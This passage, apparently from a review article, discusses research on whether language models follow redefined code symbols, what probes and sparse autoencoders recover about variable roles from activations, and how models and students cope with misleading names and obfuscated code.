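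Miceli-Barone and colleagues also gave the models hints in conversation. ChatGPT correctly explained that the first line exchanged `len` and `print`, but kept returning to `print(len(x))`, even after several corrections. GPT-4 gave the same explanation and first changed its answer to `len(x)`. When asked whether that was right, it produced `len(print(x))`. The researchers describe this as a failure to write the correct program even with cues, but GPT-4's last answer in the printed conversation is correct.

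### Predicting code and following definitions

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that language models rely on "weak, unstable, mostly lexical correlations" and lack a deep understanding of code. However, the models in the main experiment were trained to predict text that people write, and hardly anyone exchanges `len` and `print`. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly explains inverse scaling by suggesting that larger and more confident models may choose a wrong answer more consistently if it is more probable as text than the right one.

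Programmers sometimes redefine built-in functions, but usually with a replacement that works similarly. For example, code that supports both Python 2 and Python 3 may contain the line `range = xrange`, and later calls to `range` look the same as they would without it. A model that learned to disregard such lines would predict most real code well.

That would still be a shortcut, because it fails when a redefinition changes what a name does. So this explanation supports the first half of the researchers' conclusion but casts doubt on the second, since a model that predicts typical code may be able to follow an unusual definition if the task calls for it.

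Two of the researchers' tests count against the idea that the models were only predicting what people would write. In the first, chat models had to choose the correct program rather than the most typical one. In the second, the researchers gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, a prompt in which two functions used exchanged names correctly. The model then had to complete a third function after `any` and `all` had been exchanged, and it used both in their ordinary senses. A good predictor of text should have followed the prompt's consistent use of exchanged names. But the second test was a manual trial with one prompt, so it is weak evidence.

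Scoring both bodies with and without the first line, which swaps the two functions, would show whether that line affects the model's predictions. If the correct body's share of the probability rises from one in a billion without the line to one in a hundred with it, the model still fails, but the line has had a large effect. If the share hardly changes, the model makes no use of the line. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report only the scores with the line included, so their results fit either case.

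Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, made this comparison with English words. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the newly assigned word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. Adding a sentence that used "mouse" normally made "mouse" the more probable completion again, although such sentences had little effect without the instruction.

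So this model used the definition, but it also treated later usage as evidence of what the words meant. The docstring "Print the length of x" might similarly weaken the effect of exchanging `len` and `print`, because it uses "print" in the ordinary sense. Removing the docstring and giving the function a neutral name would test this.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that replies with a single number cannot write out its reasoning about the exchange before answering. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.65% when it answered directly and 1.90% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1 nano, from 2025, rose from 2.80% to 14.35% when prompted to reason step by step.

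Models trained to reason at length did far better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.0% on a tenth of the test set, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini also scored much higher than GPT-4o-mini. The test programs have been public since 2023, so R1 may have seen some of them in training, but GPT-4.1 nano may have too, and it still failed.

This is good evidence that the failure is not a general limit of language models. However, R1 differs from the small GPT models in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would measure that.

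The same researchers tried to train the skill through a game in which one model alters a program and another must find an input that reveals the difference. After training, GPT-4o-mini's score for direct answers rose to 5.35%, while GPT-4.1 nano's fell slightly to 2.50%.

In a related experiment, reported in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out the final values of variables in short programs written in a small C-like language. They gave the models formal rules for running the programs, which removed the doubt about what the models were supposed to predict. In one condition, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar symbols, so `5 + 2` gave 3. In another, unfamiliar symbols defined only in the rules replaced the usual ones. Meaningless strings replaced the descriptive variable names in every condition.

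These are the percentages of correct final values for seven of the models, with the rules in one of the two notations tested:

| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B | 88 | 58 | 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
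| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |

DeepSeek's version of Llama could often apply new rules to unfamiliar symbols, but it almost never succeeded when the same rules gave familiar symbols a new meaning. The usual meanings must have interfered, for this model and several others. Difficulty with the rules cannot explain the gap, because the rules were the same in both cases. A sensible guess about what programmers usually write cannot explain it either, because the instructions fixed what every symbol meant.

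The task is harder than exchanging two functions, though, because it also exchanged multiplication with division and "less than" with "greater than", and one mistake could make the whole answer wrong. The results also depended on how the experimenters wrote the rules. QwQ's score with exchanged meanings fell from 71% to 7% when they used the other notation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always followed the new meanings in short programs, but not in long ones. On automatically generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, exchanging the meanings lowered its accuracy from 69% to 26%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 51% to 14%.

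Models also occasionally fail on small problems. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 logic questions. The models scored 86%, 86% and 71% on questions with redefined symbols or components. These scores correspond to one or two mistakes in seven questions, so they are weak evidence of which model is best. In one question, the prompt defined `AB`, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", but ChatGPT and Gemini still used the normal meaning to simplify the expression.

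### Does size still make it worse?

Inverse scaling with redefinitions also occurs outside code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task in which the prompt redefines a familiar symbol or word, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. In every model series, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The paper suggests that larger models become more confident in conventional meanings, which makes those meanings harder to override.

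Newer results don't show this trend clearly. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* used the same exchanged symbols as Thimmaiah and colleagues, but asked models only whether a program would run or which of five rules it would break. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, accuracy on short programs rose from 47% to 75% between the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3, and from 23% to 57% between the 3-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

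That is weaker evidence against inverse scaling than it seems, because only one of the five errors, division by zero, directly involves an exchanged symbol. A model that got everything else right would score 83%, and the best models scored about 80% with written reasoning. Larger models may have improved only on the parts of the task that did not require the new meanings.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the original likelihood test on a recent family of models, or of the Python function exchange on models from 2026. The failure persisted in GPT-4.1 nano in 2025, but the finding that loss rises with model size still covers only OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

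## Reading variable behaviour from a network's activations

When a model writes `print(len(x))` after a line that swaps `len` and `print`, the output does not show whether the model failed to detect the swap or detected it and still used the usual meanings. Researchers can investigate this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token before answering. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) searched activations for information about how individual variables behave.

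### Roles of variables

Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied the psychology of programming, sorted the common uses of variables into eleven roles. Three of them appear here, in lines that would each be inside a loop:

```python
i = i + 3                  # stepper
total = total + price      # gatherer
best = max(best, price)    # most-wanted holder
```

A stepper goes through values that are predictable from the start. A gatherer accumulates the effect of individual values, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far. Stepper and gatherer updates can both contain a plus sign, so the sign alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in whether the added amount is predictable, so the variable in `count = count + 1` is a stepper.

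Renaming `total` leaves its role unchanged, but replacing `total + price` with `max(total, price)` changes its role from gatherer to most-wanted holder. Roles can therefore be used in both halves of the two-sided test, but they don't capture everything a program does. A variable that keeps the minimum has the same role as one that keeps the maximum, and `sum(prices)` gives the same result as the summing loop without a gatherer.

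### Labelling 126,926 files

Vasson and colleagues labelled variables in 126,926 files without running the code. They used Joern to turn each file into a graph of its syntax, control flow and data dependencies, then applied rules for each role to the places where the program sets a variable. The rules for a most-wanted holder check whether the program compares the current value with a candidate and replaces it only if the candidate is better, or uses a function such as `max`. A gatherer's updates must combine the old value with incoming data.

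These rules require more than some earlier ones. *A Study of Variable-Role-based Feature Enrichment in Neural Models of Code* (2023) defined a stepper as a numeric `for`-loop variable with arithmetic updates, which would exclude the `i` in a `while` loop.

The files contain about 3.5 million variables, of which 1,737,758 received at least one role. About three quarters of the labels were "fixed value", which means the variable keeps its first value. There were 37,006 steppers, but only 4,794 gatherers and 1,499 most-wanted holders.

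To check the rules' labels, a person assigned roles to 660 variables without seeing those labels. About 86% of the rules' labels matched the person's, but the rules found only 68% of the roles that the person did. They did best on most-wanted holders, finding all 19, and worst on variables that hold the most recent value, finding 47%. They also missed 42% of the steppers, so some variables treated as non-steppers in the later tests were probably steppers. The sample deliberately included many rare roles and suggestive names, so these percentages don't apply to the whole collection.

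### Probes and sparse autoencoders

For each role, Vasson and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations for one token at one layer. A high score means the variable probably has the role. The language model does not change during this training.

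They also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few components from a very long list:

activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

For any given token, most of the strengths are zero. The components, called features, often respond to something people can recognize. In Gemma 3 4B, a feature associated with most-wanted holders responded to `if x < min` and to the English phrase "to find the lowest fares".

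The experiments covered four layers in each of five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. These models process text from left to right, so at the first `total` in `total = total + price` they have not yet received the plus sign. The researchers therefore inserted a line such as `print(total)` after the update and read the activations at this later `total`.

### Ruling out surface explanations

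If gatherers mostly occur in long functions with several loops, a probe could score well just by detecting such functions. The researchers therefore paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked it, in the same programming language and with the same kind of declaration. They also chose partners with similar names and similar numbers of loops, branches and assignments.

On 4,238 such pairs, the probes had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the best single features. Average precision measures how consistently variables with the role score higher than those without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.50 here if every variable gets the same score. Combining 64 features closed much of the gap to the probes, so the information was spread over several features.

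Matching cannot remove every surface cue, so the researchers also trained two surface baselines on short character sequences. One baseline received only the variable's name, and the other received all the code up to the point where the probe read the activations. The probes beat both for every role and model. For most-wanted holders, the probes averaged 0.95 and the code baseline 0.90. This margin was small, probably because a comparison followed by an assignment is easy to recognize.

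Two further tests changed the programs. The first replaced the names of both variables in 100 pairs per role with neutral names and left all other names unchanged. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen variable with the role ranks above a randomly chosen one without it. The second removed the variable's role with an edit, such as changing `total += result` to `total = result`, and the variable had to score higher before the edit than after it.

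| Test | Probes | Code baseline | Name baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | about 0.89 | 0.740 | 0.602 |
| Neutral names | 0.878–0.887 | 0.723 | 0.492 |
| Original ranked above edited version | 0.813–0.877 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

With neutral names, the probes' scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, so the variable's own name was not their main source of information. The name baseline fell to about chance, as expected. It also scored exactly 0.500 on the edited programs, because the edits had not changed the names and ties counted as half.

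The edits are the strongest evidence that the activations contain information about behaviour. The probes beat the code baseline by only 6 to 13 points, and a better baseline might reduce that lead. Counts of small pieces of the syntax tree, which distinguished programming problems well in Mou and colleagues' experiments, would be harder to beat than character sequences.

The results depend heavily on where the probe reads the activations. At the variable's original position, separately trained probes ranked the original above the edited version only 50% to 59% of the time, since the edited text often came after that position. At the end of the statement, with no inserted line, they did so 79% to 92% of the time, so the inserted line was not essential.

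### Good ranking, poor classification

The probes still accepted 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role that the edit had removed. An invented example with three gatherers shows how this is possible when most pairs are in the right order. The probe accepts a variable if its score is above 0.5:

| Gatherer | Original score | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 |
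| C | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Every original scores higher than its edited version, so the paired accuracy is 100%. But the probe still accepts two of the three edited variables, because their scores drop without falling below 0.5.

Vasson and colleagues had set the real thresholds using variables from different programs. An edited variable is harder to classify because its name, its loop and nearly all its surroundings stay the same. The scores evidently depended heavily on these surroundings as well as on the update. If a pair counted only when the probe classified both versions correctly, the probes could not have scored above about 32%. A threshold set on edited programs might do better.

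Some of the edited variables may really have kept their roles. Language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the 1,698 edits, but nobody ran the programs, and no person checked the reviews. Still, bad edits would have to be very common to explain an acceptance rate of about 70%.

Single features could fail even at ranking. One feature in Gemma 3 4B ranked one-way flags, which are true-or-false variables such as `found` that change at most once, above variables without that role 95% of the time. When the comparison variables were instead flags edited so that they could change back, this fell to 35%, worse than chance. An automatic description of the feature is "boolean data types", which suggests that it detects true-or-false variables in general. That would help distinguish flags from ordinary variables, but not from the edited flags, which are also true-or-false.

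### Information that a network does not need

A probe can recover information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that judge whether one English sentence follows from another. They trained some only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Afterwards, a probe on one such network distinguished past from present with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe on a network trained on both tenses was equally accurate.

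Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When the researchers started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% for the same type of network trained on both tenses. A language model may likewise carry information about `total` that was useful for some other prediction, or that it never discarded.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a model can use a property only if the property can be extracted from its activations, but that extracting it does not prove the model uses it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), six models tracked a variable's value through Python programs. Even when a model answered wrongly, a probe recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as chance, so the models had computed useful information about the value that their answers did not reflect.

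Asking a model directly is another way to find out how much of the information it can use. Vasson and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a role's definition, the code and eight solved examples, and asked whether a variable had that role. It was right about 66% of the time. The probes for the five models averaged about 83%. They were tested on a different set of matched variables, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the activations contained more information than the models could express in their answers.

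*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside the network. It measures what a probe can recover from an activation, then tests whether the model's remaining layers can produce the answer from that activation without the original code. Vasson and colleagues report that the probe sometimes succeeds at an earlier layer than the model does.

### Changing activations to test their use

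To test whether a network uses some information, an experimenter can change the activations that contain it. An early method, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removes information about a property from the activations and measures how much worse the network does at its main task. Another approach copies activations from one run of the network into another.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) used copying of activations to show that a small network trained from scratch follows variables. The network had to trace assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` to find the value of `z`. During training it first learned the shortcut of answering with a number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 56% because long chains tended to start there. Later it learned to follow the chain and got over 99.9% right.

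To trace the value, the researchers ran a second program with a different number in place of the 8 and copied its activations into the original run, one position at a time. If the answer changed to the new number, the copied activations must have carried the value the network used. The answer changed in this way at positions along the chain from `b` to `q` to `z`. But when the correct number was on the first line, the network often sent it straight to the end of the program, as the old shortcut would. The general method had developed on top of the shortcut without fully replacing it, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

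Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied the technique to misleading words. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which, for example, a function's words mention odd numbers but its code tests for even ones. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often followed the words when predicting the output. The researchers then copied activations between the consistent and conflicting versions and calculated a recovery score:

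recovery = (preference after copying − preference before) / (preference in the other version − preference before)

A score of 1 means that copying the activations shifted the model's preference between the two answers fully to that of the other version. At the changed word, the median score was about 1, usually in an early layer. This is expected because replacing the activations of the only altered word so early is almost the same as changing the text. The middle layers are more informative. Copying the activations of a few unchanged tokens there, such as the `0` in a test for even numbers, gave a median score of 0.52. The misleading word had therefore affected how the model processed the code itself.

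The researchers' results show that the models used the conflicting information, which a probe could not have established. The results don't measure how common such errors are, because the researchers kept only programs that misled at least one of the four models.

### Steering with role features

Vasson and colleagues tried to change the roles in the code that models write. They chose features associated with a role and added the feature's direction to the activations while the model generated a program:

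new activations = old activations + α × direction

A larger α gives a stronger push. In other runs, they removed the direction by changing the network's weights so that no layer could write along it. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each.

Removal often made a role disappear from the generated programs, but the programs rarely worked afterwards. Each case below combines one feature with one problem:

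| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed | Tests had also passed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

The researchers repeated the interventions with random features. When they counted a role change only if the tests passed, the originally selected features did better than the random ones by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points for removal and 0.9 to 1.9 for addition, but these differences could all be due to chance. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the most-wanted-holder feature eliminated the role every time, but so did removing one of the random features.

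Individual successes can therefore be misleading. In one case, steering turned a program that only returned 0 into a working search with a most-wanted holder. In another, it replaced a correct check for whether one string contains another with a check for whether the two are equal. When the researchers picked six cases at random, all six programs failed their tests.

They also tried limiting the push to strengths that would not make the programs less accurate. With that limit, the best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role. In the remaining one, the role appeared in a working program for one of five problems, the same number as with a random direction.

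This is weak evidence that the models do not use role information. Forbidding a gatherer should make many summing programs fail, unless the model switches to something like `sum(prices)`. A feature may also capture only part of the information, with copies elsewhere in the network. And the models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 problems without any intervention, so there were few working programs in which to observe a clean change of role. Copying activations between a summing program and its edited version, as Abdelsalam and colleagues did with conflicting words, would be a more precise test.

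### Links between keywords and variables

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about what code models encode in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They studied models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python functions. They report that the models encode links among keywords and other syntax, and links among identifiers, but not links between the two groups. If so, a model would have trouble connecting an `if` to the variable whose value decides which branch runs.

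Anand and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a Transformer's attention heads. Each head has its own values for how strongly every token draws on the others, and they counted two tokens as linked when this value was above 0.05. Earlier work had used 0.3, which excludes more than 99.5% of the values and favours heads that mostly link each token to the next one. In one of CodeBERT's heads, `if` was linked to `is` but not to the variable `ignore` in the same condition.

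To compare attention with the syntax tree, they counted how many links they would have to add or delete to turn one into the other. The count per token was 1.5 to 2 times as high when the tree included links between syntax and identifiers, and they concluded that the models do not encode such links. The calculation does not support so strong a claim. Suppose the tree gains N links, and a share p of them is already in the attention map. The N(1 − p) missing links now have to be added, but the Np links already there no longer have to be deleted:

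change in the count = N(1 − p) − Np = N(1 − 2p)

The count rises whenever p is below one half. The attention maps contained only 30% to 40% of syntactic links overall, so a rise would be likely even if links between keywords and variables were no rarer than other links. The comparison also used one head per layer, so the missing links could have been in another head.

Attention is an uncertain guide to what a model uses. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that usually link an English verb to its subject. They forced these heads to attend to a different noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". On a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means "bed", the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model must have had other ways to identify the subject. A code model could similarly connect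 `if` to `ignore` without a strong direct attention link.

Anand and colleagues also examined activations by grouping pairs of tokens and checking whether new pairs fell into the right group. One task was to tell how far apart a keyword and another token are in the syntax tree. There were five possible distances, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For keywords paired with identifiers, the models' average accuracies ranged from 51% to 67%. Six of the eight models in the main results did worse on these pairs than on keywords paired with any token, but CodeGen and the smallest CodeT5+ did slightly better. Another task was to tell whether a keyword and an identifier belong to the same small piece of the tree, and the models recognized 74% to 87% of the pairs that do. The activations contain some of this information, but not enough to recover it reliably.

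These results don't show whether a model uses `total` near `for` as a shortcut. In `for price in prices:`, the keyword is syntactically linked to `price` and `prices`, while `total` is on other lines. A model could also treat `for` and `total` as separate pieces of evidence and add them up.

### Filling in a hidden comparison

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, tested some of the same models without a probe and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They hid one comparison operator in a Java program and had the model fill it in. For example, the hidden operator here is `==`:

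```java
if (a == b) { return true; } else { return false; }
```

They then swapped the two branches, so that the program began with `return false`. The operator then has to become `!=` to keep the behaviour the same. A model that always chose the most common operator would be right for at most one of the two versions. In a second test, they swapped the sides of the comparison, which turns `a < b` into `b > a`.

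| Model | Both versions right, branches swapped | Both versions right, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on English | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| CodeBERT | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.2% | 90.7% |

Renaming local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on lowered GraphCodeBERT's scores only to 64.6% and 86.1%. The model also relied on the relevant part of the program. It got both versions right for 31% of the branch-swapped programs when only the ten tokens after the operator were visible.

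Ahmed and colleagues conclude that code models learn meaning "beyond superficial features", but their detailed results suggest a more limited ability. After the branches were swapped, GraphCodeBERT chose the right operator for about 80% of comparisons with `==` or `!=`, but only 23% of those with `<`, `>`, `<=` or `>=`, down from 58% before the swap. The opposite of `<` is `>=`, and the model often left out the "or equal" part.

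Common coding patterns could explain much of the success with `==` and `!=`. Programmers often write `if (x != null)` before code that uses `x`, and `if (x == null)` before code that creates it. A model that has learned both patterns could choose the right operator from the next few lines without working out what the whole program does.

The researchers' best reply is that GraphCodeBERT got both versions right 53% of the time when neither condition appeared in its training data. However, they searched for the exact text, so `invoice == null` would count as new if the training data had only `customer == null`. Renaming the variables raised the share of programs with two new conditions from 55% to 83%, although the underlying patterns were the same.

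### Where the three studies conflict

The findings conflict most clearly on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which both Anand and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues tested. Anand and colleagues argue that such models cannot work out which path a program will take. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, however, GraphCodeBERT could usually choose the operator that sends a program down the right branch, even when variable names were uninformative. Differences in method explain most of this conflict. A model can answer correctly despite a weak link in its attention map, and it may need only a familiar pattern to choose the correct operator. One study also used Python and the other Java, so the programming language could account for part of the difference.

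The studies also disagree about model size. Anand and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters encoded less about code than smaller ones, while Vasson and colleagues recovered roles from models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different properties. Knowing that `total` accumulates prices helps a model predict the next line, while the distance between two tokens in a syntax tree matters little in itself. The newer models were also trained differently. Neither study tested the same property in small and large models from both generations, so they don't show whether size or training matters more.

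Anand and colleagues also warn that linear probes can miss information. They often needed more groups than there were labels, which suggests that straight boundaries were not enough. Vasson and colleagues' linear probes still worked well. If the warning applies to roles, the activations may contain more information about them than these probes recovered.

Vasson and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both found that renaming had small effects, but misleading names often changed the outputs in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Vasson and colleagues renamed only one variable at a time, and their main renaming test used neutral names, which add no false cue. Their examples also included a misleading version, with `total` renamed to `idx`. If a probe still detected that `idx` was a gatherer when the model's answer followed the false name, that would show that the model had the right information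 and did not use it.

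## Students and reasoning models on obfuscated code

False names sometimes mislead a model in ordinary code, where no experimenter has planted them. One animation script, about 50 lines long, contained this JavaScript function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain the script. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused the error, but `multiplier` and `offset` did not.

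A programmer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, so reliance on names may not be a defect unique to neural networks. Gemma also answered without a separate reasoning phase, and a model that worked through the arithmetic first might have avoided the error. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* is relevant to both points because it tested language models on functions that a group of students had already attempted.

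### Fifty students and twenty functions

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict what short functions return for a given input. Ten of the functions were in Python and ten in JavaScript, all with fewer than 15 lines. The students had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions. They could use pencil and paper but could not run code.

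Obfuscation is rewriting that makes code hard to read while preserving its behaviour. Each function came in five versions, and no student saw two versions of the same function:

- the original
- plain renaming, with meaningless names such as `var_bc5a`
- misleading renaming, with real names from unrelated code
- altered control flow
- plain renaming and altered control flow together

In one misleading version, a function called `fibfib`, which computes a relative of the Fibonacci sequence, became `smoothArea`.

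The same research group then tested seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used 21 prompts and ran one of them five times, which gave 500 answers per model for each version.

Nguyen and colleagues called every function `myFunct`, except in the misleading version, where each function had a false name. Even the "original" functions therefore lacked an important cue, a descriptive name. The misleading version replaced true variable names with false ones and also added a false function name, the kind of name that had the largest effect on summaries in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

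### Control-flow flattening

The usual way to obscure control flow is flattening. As *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) describes it, flattening turns a function into a single loop in which a control variable determines what runs next. This is a flattened version of the summing function:

```python
def sum_prices(prices):
    state = 0
    while state != 3:
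        if state == 0:
            total, i = 0, 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            state = 2 if i < len(prices) else 3
        elif state == 2:
            total = total + prices[i]
            i = i + 1
            state = 1
    return total
```

Given 3, 5, 2, it still returns 10. State 0 sets the starting values, state 1 checks whether any prices remain, and state 2 adds one price and goes back to state 1. The original loop now exists only as `state` alternating between 1 and 2, so a reader has to track `state` to find it.

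The tools that altered the students' functions made milder changes, which differed between the two languages. In the printed Python example, a whole `for` loop stays intact inside one state. The JavaScript example has no control variable. Instead, small helper functions replace the operators, so `i < n` becomes `op.lt(i, n)`. Some JavaScript numbers also appeared in hexadecimal, which confused several students. Comparing the two languages on these versions therefore partly means comparing two kinds of rewriting.

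### Missing names and false names

These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| | Original | Plain renaming | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Renaming and altered flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
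| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The two best models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("R1-Distill" from here on) and SmolLM3-3B, write out long reasoning before they answer. Plain renaming hardly affected them, so they evidently did not need the original variable names, but misleading names lowered their scores by 12.0 and 10.8 percentage points. The misleading names came from random code and did not suggest any particular output, so nobody could check whether the wrong answers followed the names. Shen and colleagues' test, a choice between two descriptions, did allow that check.

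Four models did better after plain renaming than on the original code. The researchers suggest that removing names can discourage superficial pattern matching. For R1-Distill, though, the gain was two answers in 500. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, but only in JavaScript, where its accuracy rose from 10% to 30%, while in Python it fell from 21% to 16%.

The students lost 2.4 points to misleading names, much less than R1-Distill did, but their true loss could be as large as the model's. They gave only 131 answers on the original functions and 121 on the misleading ones, and with samples of that size, chance can shift the difference by about 12 points either way.

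Splitting the results by language changes the comparison:

| | Original | Plain renaming | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, JavaScript | 43% | 21% | 26% |
| R1-Distill, JavaScript | 58% | 58% | 38% |
| Students, Python | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| R1-Distill, Python | 70% | 70% | 65% |

In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the students' scores by 17 points and R1-Distill's by 20. Meaningless names lowered the students' scores even more, so losing the true names seems to have hurt them more than being misled by false ones. In Python, the students scored higher with either kind of renaming than with the original names. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the original Python names had led students to guess hastily, but with about 60 answers in each cell, the rise could also be due to chance.

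For most versions of the code, students' correct answers tended to be quicker than their wrong ones, as expected if some students found the code easy. With misleading names, correct answers were slower than wrong ones in both languages. Students who answered quickly had probably trusted the names, while those who took longer traced the code. Earlier research cited by Shen and colleagues also found that misleading "beacons", the familiar features by which programmers recognise what code does, can lead people to a false first interpretation. People as well as models can therefore rely on names, but these data are too few to show which rely on them more.

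### The most experienced students

Students with the most experience in the question's language, a year or more, appeared to benefit from misleading names. They were right 40.5% of the time on original code and 55.6% of the time on code with misleading names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* interprets this as a sign that experts reason from structure, and notes that no model showed the same rise.

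The percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27. Four fewer correct answers among the 27 would have made the two rates almost equal. The "experts" were also undergraduates, at most 20 of them, and they saw versions of different functions. Professional developers might well resist false names better than beginners do, but a difference of four answers is too small to show it.

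### Weak models and floor effects

Phi-4-mini lost only 1.6 points when names were misleading, but its score was only 6.0 to begin with. Because of this floor effect, the small drop does not show that the model is robust to misleading names. The same is true of Qwen3-0.6B.

Phi-4-mini's low average also depended heavily on the prompts. With the basic prompt, it got none of the 20 original functions right. With a prompt that asked for line-by-line simulation and included a solved example, it got 13 right, but only 7 after plain renaming and 9 with misleading names. This substantial sensitivity to renaming was not visible in the average over all prompts.

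### Do models and students find the same code hard?

To compare difficulty, the researchers correlated the students' accuracy on each version of each function with each model's. The rank correlations were between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained to reason, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three. Phi-4-mini had the highest correlation although it was among the least accurate models, so low accuracy alone does not explain why the correlations for the other three were close to zero.

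Students and models can find the same functions hard even if they use different methods. A function with many steps is hard both for anyone who traces it and for a model that guesses from familiar patterns. Part of the correlation may also come from the programming language, since both the students and the best models did better overall in Python. Calculating the correlation separately for each language would show how much remains. The student scores are also noisy because there were only about six answers for each version of each function.

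The explanation for why altered control flow does harm has a similar problem. Models did worse on altered Python functions that had more states, and the researchers attribute this to having to track those states. The correlation was −0.20, so the number of states accounts for only about 4% of the variation. There were only ten Python functions, and those with more states probably had more statements before they were altered.

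### Confident wrong answers

A wrong answer does more damage if the model seems sure of it. Using a larger set of 50 functions and nine models, the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens a model wrote:

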